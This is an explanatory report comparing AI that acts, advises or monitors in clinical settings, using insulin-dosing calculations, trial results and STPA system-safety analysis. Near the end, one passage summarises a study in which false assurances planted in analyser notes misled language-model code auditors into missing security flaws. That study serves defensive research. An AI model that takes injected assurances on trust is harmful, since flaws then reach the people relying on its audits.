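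Penda then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random, and the researchers studied 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main phase, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

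The improvement depended on clinicians acting on the warnings. The software also ran invisibly for the clinicians without the tool, so the researchers could see which warnings they would have received. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them. Penda made the software faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others. In the early phase, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been due to chance.

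One infant with low oxygen died after an early visit in which the tool generated several red warnings, including a recommendation to give oxygen. The researchers couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the warnings.

The tool's colours were informative, but a green tick was far from a guarantee against significant errors. The table shows how often the independent doctors found such an error, by the last colour the tool gave for that part of the visit.

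| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

A clinician who took green to mean the treatment was right would have been wrong about a third of the time, according to the doctors' ratings. But two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

### Why fewer errors might not mean healthier patients

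*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second study, which tested whether patients were better off. The randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics compared patients of clinical officers with and without AI Consult. It counted treatment failures within 14 days, including return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

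Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups came from different mixes of clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant.

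As in the earlier study, clinicians wrote better notes when they had the tool. A panel of Kenyan doctors was also more likely to consider their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. There are several reasons why this might not show up in patients' health two weeks later.

The trial was probably too small to detect the tool's likely effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall only from 2% to about 1.7%. But many patients with a cold will recover even if a clinician prescribes a useless antibiotic, and some patients will get worse despite perfect treatment, so the expected difference is even smaller. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to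 detect a meaningful difference.

By checking on patients after only two weeks, the trial could also miss later benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. He might have seemed fine two weeks later, in which case the trial would have counted no benefit from an alert that could save his life.

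What patients do after a visit is also an imperfect measure of their care. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for help, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues think this difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed.

Clinicians also ignored much of the tool's advice. The panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 outputs with red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% of the outputs fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. These warnings were far more trustworthy than the insulin monitor's alerts, so a low rate of false alarms evidently isn't enough to make people comply.

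The better notes may partly reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. Both groups of reviewers judged care from what clinicians had written, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same treatment look better.

Clinicians may also have become less careful because they expected the tool to catch their mistakes, which would have cancelled some of the benefit, but the evidence is mildly against this. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, and didn't fall among the others. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered warnings. But this measure covers only mistakes that the tool can detect, and neither study tested whether clinicians became worse at noticing the ones it misses.

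## One model in three roles: a worked comparison

To find out which role is safest for the insulin model, a hospital has to combine several error rates. The example below does this for 100,000 doses. Its starting figures are invented, so it can show what the answer depends on but not which role is safest in a real hospital.

A dose counts as wrong if it is far enough off to matter, and right otherwise. Without AI, the nurses get 5% of doses wrong, or 5,000 doses. Real error rates can be higher. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a review of studies in which observers watched staff give drugs of all kinds, reports a median of 10.5%, not counting doses given at the wrong time.

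### The formulas

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of doses | 100,000 |
| h | Share of doses nurses get wrong when they choose the dose themselves | 5% |
| m | Share of doses the model gets wrong | 2% |
| b | Share of the model's wrong doses that an independent limit blocks | 0 or 50% |
| w | Share of wrong recommendations that nurses accept | 60% |
| r | Share of right recommendations that nurses accept | 95% |
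| s | Share of nurses' wrong doses that the monitor misses | 20% |
| i | Share of true alerts that nurses ignore | 20% |
| f | Share of correct doses that the monitor flags | 2% |
| c | Share of those false alarms that lead a nurse to change a right dose to a wrong one | 10% |

The number of wrong doses that reach patients is:

- **Acting:** N × m × (1 − b)
- **Advising:** N × [m × (w + (1 − w) × h) + (1 − m) × (1 − r) × h]
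- **Monitoring:** N × [h × (s + (1 − s) × i) + (1 − h) × f × c]

If the model acts, it produces 2,000 wrong doses, and without a limit on the pump they all reach patients. If a limit blocks half of them and nurses replace the blocked doses with correct ones, 1,000 wrong doses reach patients.

If the model advises, 2,000 recommendations are wrong and nurses accept 1,200 of them. They reject the other 800 and choose those doses themselves, but get 5% wrong, which adds 40 errors. They also reject 4,900 of the 98,000 right recommendations and get 5% of those doses wrong, which adds 245. The total is 1,485 wrong doses.

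If the model monitors, nurses enter 5,000 wrong doses and the monitor misses 1,000 of them. It flags the other 4,000, but nurses ignore 800 of these alerts. It also flags 1,900 correct doses, and nurses change 190 of them to wrong ones. This leaves 1,990 wrong doses in total.

Advising therefore does best unless acting has a limit, in which case acting does best. But a limit on the pump would also block wrong doses that a nurse had programmed. If it stopped half of the wrong doses in every role, about 1,000 would still get through with acting, about 1,000 with monitoring and about 740 with advising.

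Almost half of the monitoring total comes from how nurses respond to alerts. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, estimates the benefit of a second check by multiplying the person's miss rate by the AI's, but notes that people must also act on the AI's warnings. For the insulin monitor, multiplying the two rates would give 1,000 wrong doses instead of 1,990.

### Changing how the nurses behave

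Small changes in the inputs can reverse the order of the roles:

| Change from the starting values | Role affected | Wrong doses before | Wrong doses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept 95% of wrong advice | Advising | 1,485 | 2,150 |
| Nurses become less careful and get 7% of doses wrong | Monitoring | 1,990 | 2,706 |
| The monitor misses only 5% of wrong doses, and nurses ignore only 5% of true alerts | Monitoring | 1,990 | About 680 |

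With the first change, advising is more hazardous than acting without a limit. The two roles are equally hazardous when nurses accept about 87% of wrong advice.

The hospital might not notice this change, because the overall acceptance rate would rise only from 94.3% to 95%. Acceptance rates in practice are similarly high. In *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management*, home-care nurses followed 95.8% of the software's adjustments to long-acting insulin. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, nurses overruled only 59 of 3,285 suggested doses.

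Nurses can also reject advice they should accept. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten sets of human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if they were right, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right.

Suppose nurses worked out each dose before seeing the model's and then behaved in the same way. If their errors were independent of the model's:

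- They would be wrong and the model right on 4,900 doses, and they would keep 3,234 of their wrong doses.
- They would be right and the model wrong on 1,900 doses, and they would switch to 380 of the model's wrong doses.
- Both would be wrong on 100 doses.

That makes 3,714 wrong doses, far more than when the model acts or monitors at the starting values, even though the nurses resisted most of the bad advice. Nurses using real insulin software accept its doses at high rates, which makes this case less likely than the opposite one, but they may not have worked out their own dose before seeing the software's.

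The 7% error rate is based on the assumption that people take less care when a monitor can catch their mistakes. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, looked for this effect in professional tennis. From 2006, players could challenge an official's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would publicly overturn wrong calls. For balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line, the officials' initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with Hawk-Eye review than without, a difference that could be due to chance. But for serves landing within 20 millimetres, the error rate was 7.3 points higher with review.

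So a monitor doesn't necessarily make people less careful overall, though they may still do worse on the hardest cases. But a whole stadium could see the officials' mistakes, which gave them a reason to be careful that a nurse with a private alert lacks. Even if nurses became careless, they would have to get more than about 13% of doses wrong before the insulin monitor did more harm than good.

Two studies of pharmacists suggest how many errors get past a person and a monitor together. In the insulin example, that share is 36% at the starting values and about 10% in the best case. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, planted 91 prescribing errors in 40 written cases. Pharmacists found 46% of them alone and 61% with a language model, so 39% still got through. The differences between the arrangements weren't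 statistically significant. With the model's help, the pharmacists found fewer of the dosage errors, which are the kind the insulin monitor has to catch, at 43% instead of 52%.

The result was much better in the other study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, where a language model raised the share of errors pharmacists detected from 55% to 98%, with almost no change in false alarms. The best case for the insulin monitor is therefore plausible. But these pharmacists' job was to look for errors, while a nurse who gets an alert is usually trying to give a patient insulin.

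### Changing how good the model is

A monitor that compares the nurse's dose with its own will tend to flag the correct doses that the model would have got wrong. Its false-alarm rate should therefore be roughly the same as the model's error rate. If that holds and the nurses' behaviour stays the same, the formulas give these numbers of wrong doses:

| Model's error rate | Acting, no limit | Advising | Monitoring |
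|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 559 | 1,848 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,485 | 1,990 |
| 6% | 6,000 | 3,955 | 2,370 |

The usual ranking, with monitoring safest and acting most dangerous, is correct for the worst model but reversed for the best. A worse model would probably also miss more of the nurses' errors, but even if it missed 40% of them, monitoring would still result in the fewest wrong doses, at 3,170.

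Improving the model helps most when it acts, because every error it avoids is one fewer wrong dose. When it advises, the number of wrong doses can't fall much below 250, because nurses still reject 5% of the right recommendations and make their own mistakes on some of those doses. When it monitors, the number depends mainly on how many mistakes the nurses make and how many of those mistakes get past the alerts.

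Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. As the AI improves, letting it decide alone eventually gives the best results, unless people also get better at using its advice. If the overlap in evidence is large enough, advice never helps.

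A fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows the same pattern. People judging whether statements were true were right 68.9% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time when they saw an estimate from GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so letting it act would have been slightly more accurate than having it advise.

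An arrangement that combined the roles did better still, at 74.9%. GPT-4o decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate. In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement would still leave some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

Berger and colleagues propose a different combination, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. When the researchers recombined existing answers in this way, the combination did better than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. If everyone's errors were independent, using it for the insulin doses would mean calling a second nurse 6,800 times and would leave about 440 wrong doses. Errors were not independent in the real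 data, where the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

### Which measurements decide the order

No ranking of the three roles holds for all inputs. Published averages can't settle the question for a particular hospital either, because results vary so much even within one role. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* combines studies of more than a million examinations. Among the programmes it covers that used AI as an independent reader of mammograms, the number of women recalled for more tests fell by as much as 20% or rose by as much as 90%, depending partly on how the programmes settled disagreements.

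The hospital therefore needs its own measurements, and which ones matter most depends on the role. Near the starting values, one more percentage point in the model's error rate adds 1,000 wrong doses if the model acts without a limit, about 620 if it advises and about 95 if it monitors. One more point in the nurses' error rate adds none if the model acts, about 57 if it advises and about 360 if it monitors.

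If the model acts, the hospital mainly has to measure the model's error rate on the hospital's own patients and the share of wrong doses that the limit blocks. If it advises, the hospital also needs separate acceptance rates for wrong and right advice. If it monitors, the hospital needs the nurses' error rate once the monitor is in use, the share of errors the monitor misses, the share of true alerts nurses ignore, and the number of right doses nurses change because of a false alarm.

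### What a count of wrong doses leaves out

The formulas treat every wrong dose as equally bad, but insulin errors vary greatly in severity. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Quality of Insulin Prescribing* cites studies in which up to a quarter of insulin errors harmed the patient. In *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, a study of an intensive care unit, miscopied glucose readings led to 30 wrong doses, ranging from 10 units too low to 3 units too high. Too little insulin and too much have different dangers, so even two errors of the same size may not be equally serious.

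A hospital could account for severity by sorting the wrong doses into types, multiplying the number of each type by its average harm, and adding up the results. This can change which role looks safest. Suppose 100 of the model's 2,000 wrong doses are large overdoses. If the model acts without a limit, patients get all 100. If it advises and nurses accept 95% of its wrong advice, they reject 100 wrong recommendations. These could be the large overdoses, since those are the easiest to notice. Advising would then lead to more wrong doses than acting, 2,150 instead of 2,000, but could do much less harm.

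A monitor can also change which mistakes people make. After Hawk-Eye arrived, the tennis officials made more mistaken "in" calls on close balls and fewer mistaken "out" calls, perhaps because overturning an "out" call could start an argument about whether to replay the point. Almog and colleagues calculated that this shift made Hawk-Eye more valuable if both mistakes were equally harmful, but less valuable if an uncorrected "in" mistake was more than about four times as harmful as an "out" mistake. Nurses who got frequent alerts about high doses might similarly start giving too little insulin, which could be better or worse depending on the patients.

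Trials can avoid some of these problems by measuring patients' glucose instead of counting wrong doses. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, patients whose doctors used the software had glucose in the target range for 84.9% of the night, compared with 81.6% for the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group had severe episodes of low glucose, so the trial couldn't show which arrangement better prevented them.

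The count also leaves out how the errors cluster. The model's 2,000 wrong doses could be one each for 2,000 patients, or 20 in a row for 100 patients who share a condition it handles badly. Repeated overdoses are more dangerous because the effects of insulin doses can overlap. Software is prone to repeating errors in this way, as the Waymo school bus violations showed. But staff are more likely to notice 20 bad doses in a row than 20 scattered ones.

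Finally, two roles can produce similar numbers of wrong doses but affect different patients. At the starting values, acting without a limit gives 2,000 wrong doses and monitoring gives 1,990. But if the model's errors are independent of the nurses', a nurse would have got 1,900 of the acting model's wrong doses right, compared with only 190 of those under monitoring. A hospital may find the acting model harder to justify because it harms more patients who would have been safe without the software, even though it also prevents more of the nurses' errors.

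Some groups of patients may be worse off even when the total number of wrong doses falls. Suppose a tenth of the doses are for people with kidney disease, and the model gets 11% of those wrong but only 1% of the others. Its overall error rate is still 2%, below the nurses' 5%. If the nurses are equally accurate with all patients, letting the model act more than doubles the number of wrong doses for people with kidney disease, from 500 to 1,100.

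Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily remove such inequalities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Seeing an algorithm's risk score didn't make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity.

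## Why the surrounding system can matter more than the role

The number of wrong insulin doses in each role depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how often nurses accept its advice and whether the pump has a limit. Some safety engineers go further and argue that only a whole system can be safe or dangerous, not a component such as an AI model.

The *STPA Handbook* describes a car rental company in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device in its cars, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device. Nobody could drive the cars off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device was a filter that raised a false alarm, but no part of it had broken, and it would have caused no trouble in a car park.

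### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies software safety, argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that software can't catch fire or explode; it only sends signals, and whether they do damage depends on what receives them. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

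Leveson (2026) also separates safety from reliability, which is how consistently something does its job. *Safety-III* states, "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

She does allow that a component can have hazards of its own, such as sharp edges on a valve that could cut whoever handles it. But those edges don't affect whether the valve could help release radiation from a power plant, which is the hazard people care about.

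Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's ideas to AI and criticises researchers for concentrating on the model and neglecting how people use it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, makes a similar case. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, accept that good test scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness are necessary, but not that they establish safety. (The AUC in their title is a common measure of how well a model tells two groups apart.)

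Leveson's argument that software can't hurt anyone without physical energy fits pumps and rockets better than it fits some uses of AI. Dobbe describes a scandal in the Netherlands in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many of the families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. No physical energy was involved, but the harm still came from what officials did with the system's output, which supports the broader point that software does harm through the system around it. The model's quality still matters, since a less accurate dosing model leads to more wrong doses in every role.

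Leveson is equally critical of estimating safety by combining probabilities. In her experience, almost every system that had an accident also had a calculation showing that the accident wouldn't happen. She objects mainly to calculations that leave out people and software and assume failures are independent. The insulin formulas do include people, but they work only while the error and acceptance rates stay the same, and they can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

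### How STPA works

Leveson's method for finding such failures is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. An analyst carries it out in four steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** For the insulin system, the loss is a patient's death or injury. One hazard is that the system delivers more insulin than the patient needs, and another is that it delivers less.
2. **Draw who controls what.** In the diagram, each controller is above the thing it controls. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
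3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst works out how giving it, or not giving it, could lead to one of the hazards.
4. **Write the scenarios.** The analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to find out why it might happen.

A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and the method treats them all the same way. Each has a *process model*, its representation of the current state of the thing it controls. For example, a nurse might believe that the patient has eaten lunch. Leveson considers a wrong process model the most common reason controllers take unsafe actions.

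Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be both a controller and something that others control. For example, a dosing model controls the pump it sets, while a nurse who can switch the model off controls the model. In a diagram of this system, an arrow from the nurse to the model means only that she has a way to stop it, not that she will use it in time or that the model will respond.

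### The insulin pump in three roles

All four of Leveson and Thomas's types of unsafe command can occur in each role. When the model advises or monitors, the nurse controls the pump, so the model's output isn't strictly a command. But the output can still lead her to give an unsafe command, so an analyst has to examine it in the same way as a command.

| Type | Model sets the pump | Model recommends a dose | Model checks the nurse's dose |
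|---|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | Orders no insulin although glucose is high | Shows no dose, so the nurse assumes that none is due | Raises no alert when the nurse enters 40 units instead of 4 |
| Given when it is dangerous | Orders 14 units for a patient who needs 4 | Recommends 14 units for a patient who needs 4 | Flags a correct dose of 4 units as too low, so the nurse raises it |
| Wrong time or order | Delivers the lunchtime dose an hour before lunch | Corrects its recommendation from 14 to 4 after the nurse has given 14 | Raises the alert after the pump has delivered the dose |
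| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Keeps an infusion running after glucose has fallen | Leaves the morning's dose on the screen until evening | Silences the alert after five seconds, while the nurse is at another bed |

Each entry must state the context in which the action is unsafe, because an order for 14 units is right for some patients. The *STPA Handbook* also tells analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it. If the pump blocks doses above 10 units, "orders 14 units" stays on the list because the limit could fail.

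The fourth step is to work out why the model would order 14 units for a patient who needs 4. The glucose sensor might read too high. Another hospital system might have sent the patient's weight in pounds, which the model read as kilograms. The model might have counted a meal the patient never ate. A second group of scenarios covers correct commands that go wrong after the model sends them. For example, the model orders 4 units, but the pump receives the message twice and delivers 8.

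Many of these scenarios involve missing feedback, and the feedback that is most likely to be missing depends on the role:

| Role | Feedback that may be missing | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | The model doesn't learn that the patient vomited lunch | It doses for food that the patient hasn't absorbed |
| Advises | The model doesn't learn which dose the nurse gave | It misjudges how the patient responds to insulin |
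| Monitors | The nurse doesn't learn that the monitor has stopped working | She takes its silence to mean that her doses are right |

The hazard is least obvious when the model advises. Suppose it recommends 14 units of insulin, and the nurse sensibly gives 4. The patient's glucose then falls as it should after 4 units. If the model assumes that she gave 14, it may conclude that the patient barely responds to insulin and recommend an even larger dose next time. The handbook describes this type of flaw, in which a controller assumes that somebody carried out its earlier commands. The flaw can be fixed by having the model read the delivered dose from the pump's records.

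That remedy wouldn't help if the model acted and the patient had vomited lunch, because the pump has no record of lunch. It also wouldn't alert a nurse that her monitor had stopped working. The role therefore helps an analyst know where to look for missing feedback, but only the diagram for a particular ward can show whether it is missing there.

Leveson reports in the handbook that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many that they missed, at lower cost. She invented the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Finding more ways for an accident to happen doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents, though it is hard to prevent an accident that nobody has thought of.

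### How a role changes without a redesign

A diagram drawn on the day a hospital installs its software may be wrong a year later, even if nobody has changed the code. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who concluded in 1997 that systems tend to drift towards higher risk in predictable ways, especially under pressure to cut costs. People usually depart from the written procedure for sensible reasons. They may be short of time or have found a way of working that seems better.

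A long period without accidents can speed up the drift. Leveson points out that people often take the lack of losses as a sign that the risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed. They may then become overconfident and behave in ways that increase the risk.

An advisory system can end up making the decisions. A nurse who has checked 200 of its dose recommendations and found them all right has learned that checking rarely changes anything. If she starts approving them without looking, the software is in effect setting the dose, even though it is still called advisory and her name is still on the record.

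This account of how approval becomes routine is an inference. The closest documented case is Poland's job centres, where clerks hardly ever changed the software's decision. That doesn't show whether they had checked more carefully when the system was new.

**A monitor can become the main safeguard.** On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed into a lorry crossing a Florida highway. The car didn't brake, and the driver died. Tesla's guidance required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay engaged. US investigators found that the car's design let the driver disengage for long periods, and that the system was neither designed nor able to identify a lorry crossing its path.

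Autopilot also steered the car, so it was not purely a monitor. But its obstacle detection was supposed to work alongside a driver who was also watching the road. Because the driver wasn't paying attention, the car depended on a system that couldn't detect the danger ahead.

The same change can happen on a hospital ward. Suppose nurses enter 1,000 wrong doses in a year. A second nurse checks every dose and catches 70% of the wrong ones, and an AI monitor then catches 80% of the rest. If the two checks are independent, 60 wrong doses reach patients. If the second nurse stops checking because the monitor seems to catch everything, 200 reach patients, more than three times as many, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

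**A ranked list can become a decision.** The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to build risk profiles for benefit and tax fraud. The profiles didn't establish guilt, but Dobbe explains that they determined where the government put its resources for fighting fraud. They therefore helped decide who would be investigated. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI and the law behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI was meant to steer investigations, so this wasn't drift, but it shows how much a score can determine before any official considers a particular household.

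People ranked low on a list may be harmed without anyone noticing. Kroll and colleagues discuss an American model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients. It estimated how ill each patient was from the cost of their past care. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

Suppose a clinic has time to call the first 50 patients on such a list. A Black patient who is as ill as the person in fiftieth place might be eightieth. Staff would never reach her name, so she would miss out on care without anyone deciding to refuse it. Kroll and colleagues don't describe how staff used the real model's output, so this last step is also an inference. More accurate predictions of cost wouldn't have helped her, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

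STPA isn't ideal for detecting these changes, because the diagram usually shows how people are supposed to work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with FRAM, a method that examines how ordinary variations in daily work can add up to a hazard. A simpler option is to watch what people do from time to time and redraw the diagram to match.

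### When one system's alert is another's instruction

An AI's role can also change because somebody connects its output to something new. Suppose a hospital has an AI that watches glucose sensors and alerts a nurse when a reading is high. A false alarm takes up a minute of the nurse's time. The hospital then buys a second AI that reads these alerts and raises the insulin dose automatically. Now a false alarm from the first AI can lead the second to give a patient unneeded insulin, with no person involved.

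The first AI has gone from monitoring to taking part in an action, though its software is unchanged. The company that made it may not know this. An analyst who examined each product separately could conclude that the monitor's false alarms are harmless and that the controller responds correctly to alerts. The analyst would see the hazard only on a diagram that included both products.

Chains like this predate modern AI. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and its software was designed to shut down the descent engines as soon as they detected it. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the legs produced false signals when they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software registered the noise as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

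Information can also get lost as it passes from one part of a system to the next. This happened at Kenwood High School, where the report that reached the police left out the software's uncertainty. The same can happen between two programs if the first calculates a 30% chance of a problem but passes on only the word "alert".

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether an AI in the middle of a chain checks what it receives more carefully than a busy person does. They used language models that looked for security flaws in computer code. Programmers often use a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it, and companies have begun to pass its findings to a language model for a final judgement.

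Liu and Gao took pairs of functions (short pieces of a program), one with a known flaw and the other with that flaw fixed by programmers. They gave the models notes from an analyser and sometimes replaced true notes with false ones. A *false assurance* was a note that a missing safety check was present, and a *false alarm* was a note that a present check was missing. The models could have detected both kinds by reading the code. The study covered 11 model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits.

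False assurances misled many of the models. In one comparison, deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same functions. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, four of which found 13 to 19 percentage points fewer flaws when the assurances were false.

False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. For deepseek-chat, they raised the share of fixed functions that it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%. The alarm led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it found. Reassuring notes usually gave the models no such reason to look.

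Two of the first four configurations weren't misled by false assurances, but both called most functions flawed regardless of the notes. With true notes, they recognised fewer than 40% of the fixed functions as safe. When a model is this suspicious, its warnings do little to distinguish flawed functions from safe ones.

Like a person who trusts a monitor that raises no alarm, a language model may search less carefully once another tool has reported no problem. If an analyser wrongly reported no problem in 100 flawed functions like those in the experiment, deepseek-chat would miss about 36 of them instead of 25. Adding a second AI to a chain therefore gives less protection than its scores when tested alone suggest, because the first tool's mistakes make the second more likely to fail.

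The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, tested only functions written in C and C++, and included no models from the leading American companies. When they tried to fix the problem, telling models to treat the notes with caution didn't reliably help. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes were false. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points in a new test. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

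### Can a regulator or buyer use this?

A regulator sorting thousands of products, or a hospital choosing between five, would like a grade for each product. STPA instead produces a diagram and a long list of scenarios for one hospital's arrangement, and these may not apply to the next hospital.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to inspection. That is reasonable when engineers want to improve a design, but less so when a company's product is banned because of which analyst assessed it.

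Buyers have a further problem because they see only the finished product. A later Communications of the ACM column on certifying complex systems warns that software is becoming too large and complex for anyone to establish its safety after it is built.

A vendor could also misuse the whole-system view by arguing that no model is dangerous in itself and blaming every accident on the hospital. But STPA gives responsibilities to each controller in the diagram, and the diagram can include manufacturers and regulators. For example, the vendor of a dosing model could be responsible for stating that the model must receive data from the pump on the dose delivered.

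One way to get a grade is to add it at the end of the analysis. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, proposes a risk matrix based on STPA as an alternative to the US military's usual one. The matrix keeps severity but replaces probability with how effective the safeguards are. The thesis distinguishes between safeguards built into the design, those that detect a problem and respond to it, and training and procedures.

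If built-in safeguards carry the most weight, a model that sets a pump with a hard limit could get a better grade than one that advises a nurse, where the only safeguard is an instruction to double-check. That ranking fits the evidence on how often people accept wrong advice. But the grade applies only to the model in that particular setup, and someone still has to judge how effective each safeguard is.

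The other reply is to use the role as a first sorting step. Long before anyone has drawn a diagram of the system, a regulator can usually learn from a product's description what must still happen between its output and its effect. That information and the worst harm that could result are enough to set aside a spelling checker and pick out a dosing model for closer study. An analyst can also use the role to decide what to ask first. For a model that acts, the first question is what could stop a wrong command in time. For one that advises, it is what information the user has that the model lacks. For a monitor, it is who would notice if it stopped working.

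This first step works only if it doesn't assume that monitors are safe, as some of the official schemes don't. A dose checker that is a ward's only protection against overdoses should get the same full analysis as a model that runs the pump. So should an alert that another program will treat as a command.

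## What oversight each role needs

Once a hospital knows how a failure of the insulin model would reach a patient, it can work out where to stop it. If the model acts, the best place is before the pump receives the command. If it advises, the best place is when the nurse decides whether to follow the advice. If it monitors, most of the oversight takes place in the months before anyone needs the monitor.

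| Role | Typical failure | What to measure | Main safeguard | Who must be able to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | A wrong command takes effect before anyone sees it | The model's error rate, the share of wrong commands that limits block, and how long errors go unnoticed | Narrow authority and an independent interlock | A person on duty who can switch to a fallback, with the interlock for anything faster |
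| Advises | A person adopts wrong advice | Acceptance rates for wrong and right advice, separately | A person who forms a view first and has time to check | The person who receives the advice, without asking permission |
| Monitors | Silence when something is wrong, or an alert that nobody acts on | Misses, the share of true alerts people act on, and the time since the last full test | Independence from whatever it monitors, and regular tests | One named person for each alert, who can halt the process that the AI is watching |

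Switching off a model that sets doses ends its errors, but whoever switches off a monitor also has to arrange a replacement for the protection it provided.

### Limits and fallbacks for AI that acts

The simplest way to prevent a dangerous command is to make the AI unable to give it. Several medical pilots in Utah work this way, under temporary exemptions from state rules that let companies test AI. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company excluded injectable drugs. Legion Health's AI can renew a prescription but can't start a treatment or change a dose, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It must also pass a case to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. It could still prolong a bad prescription that a clinician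 had already written.

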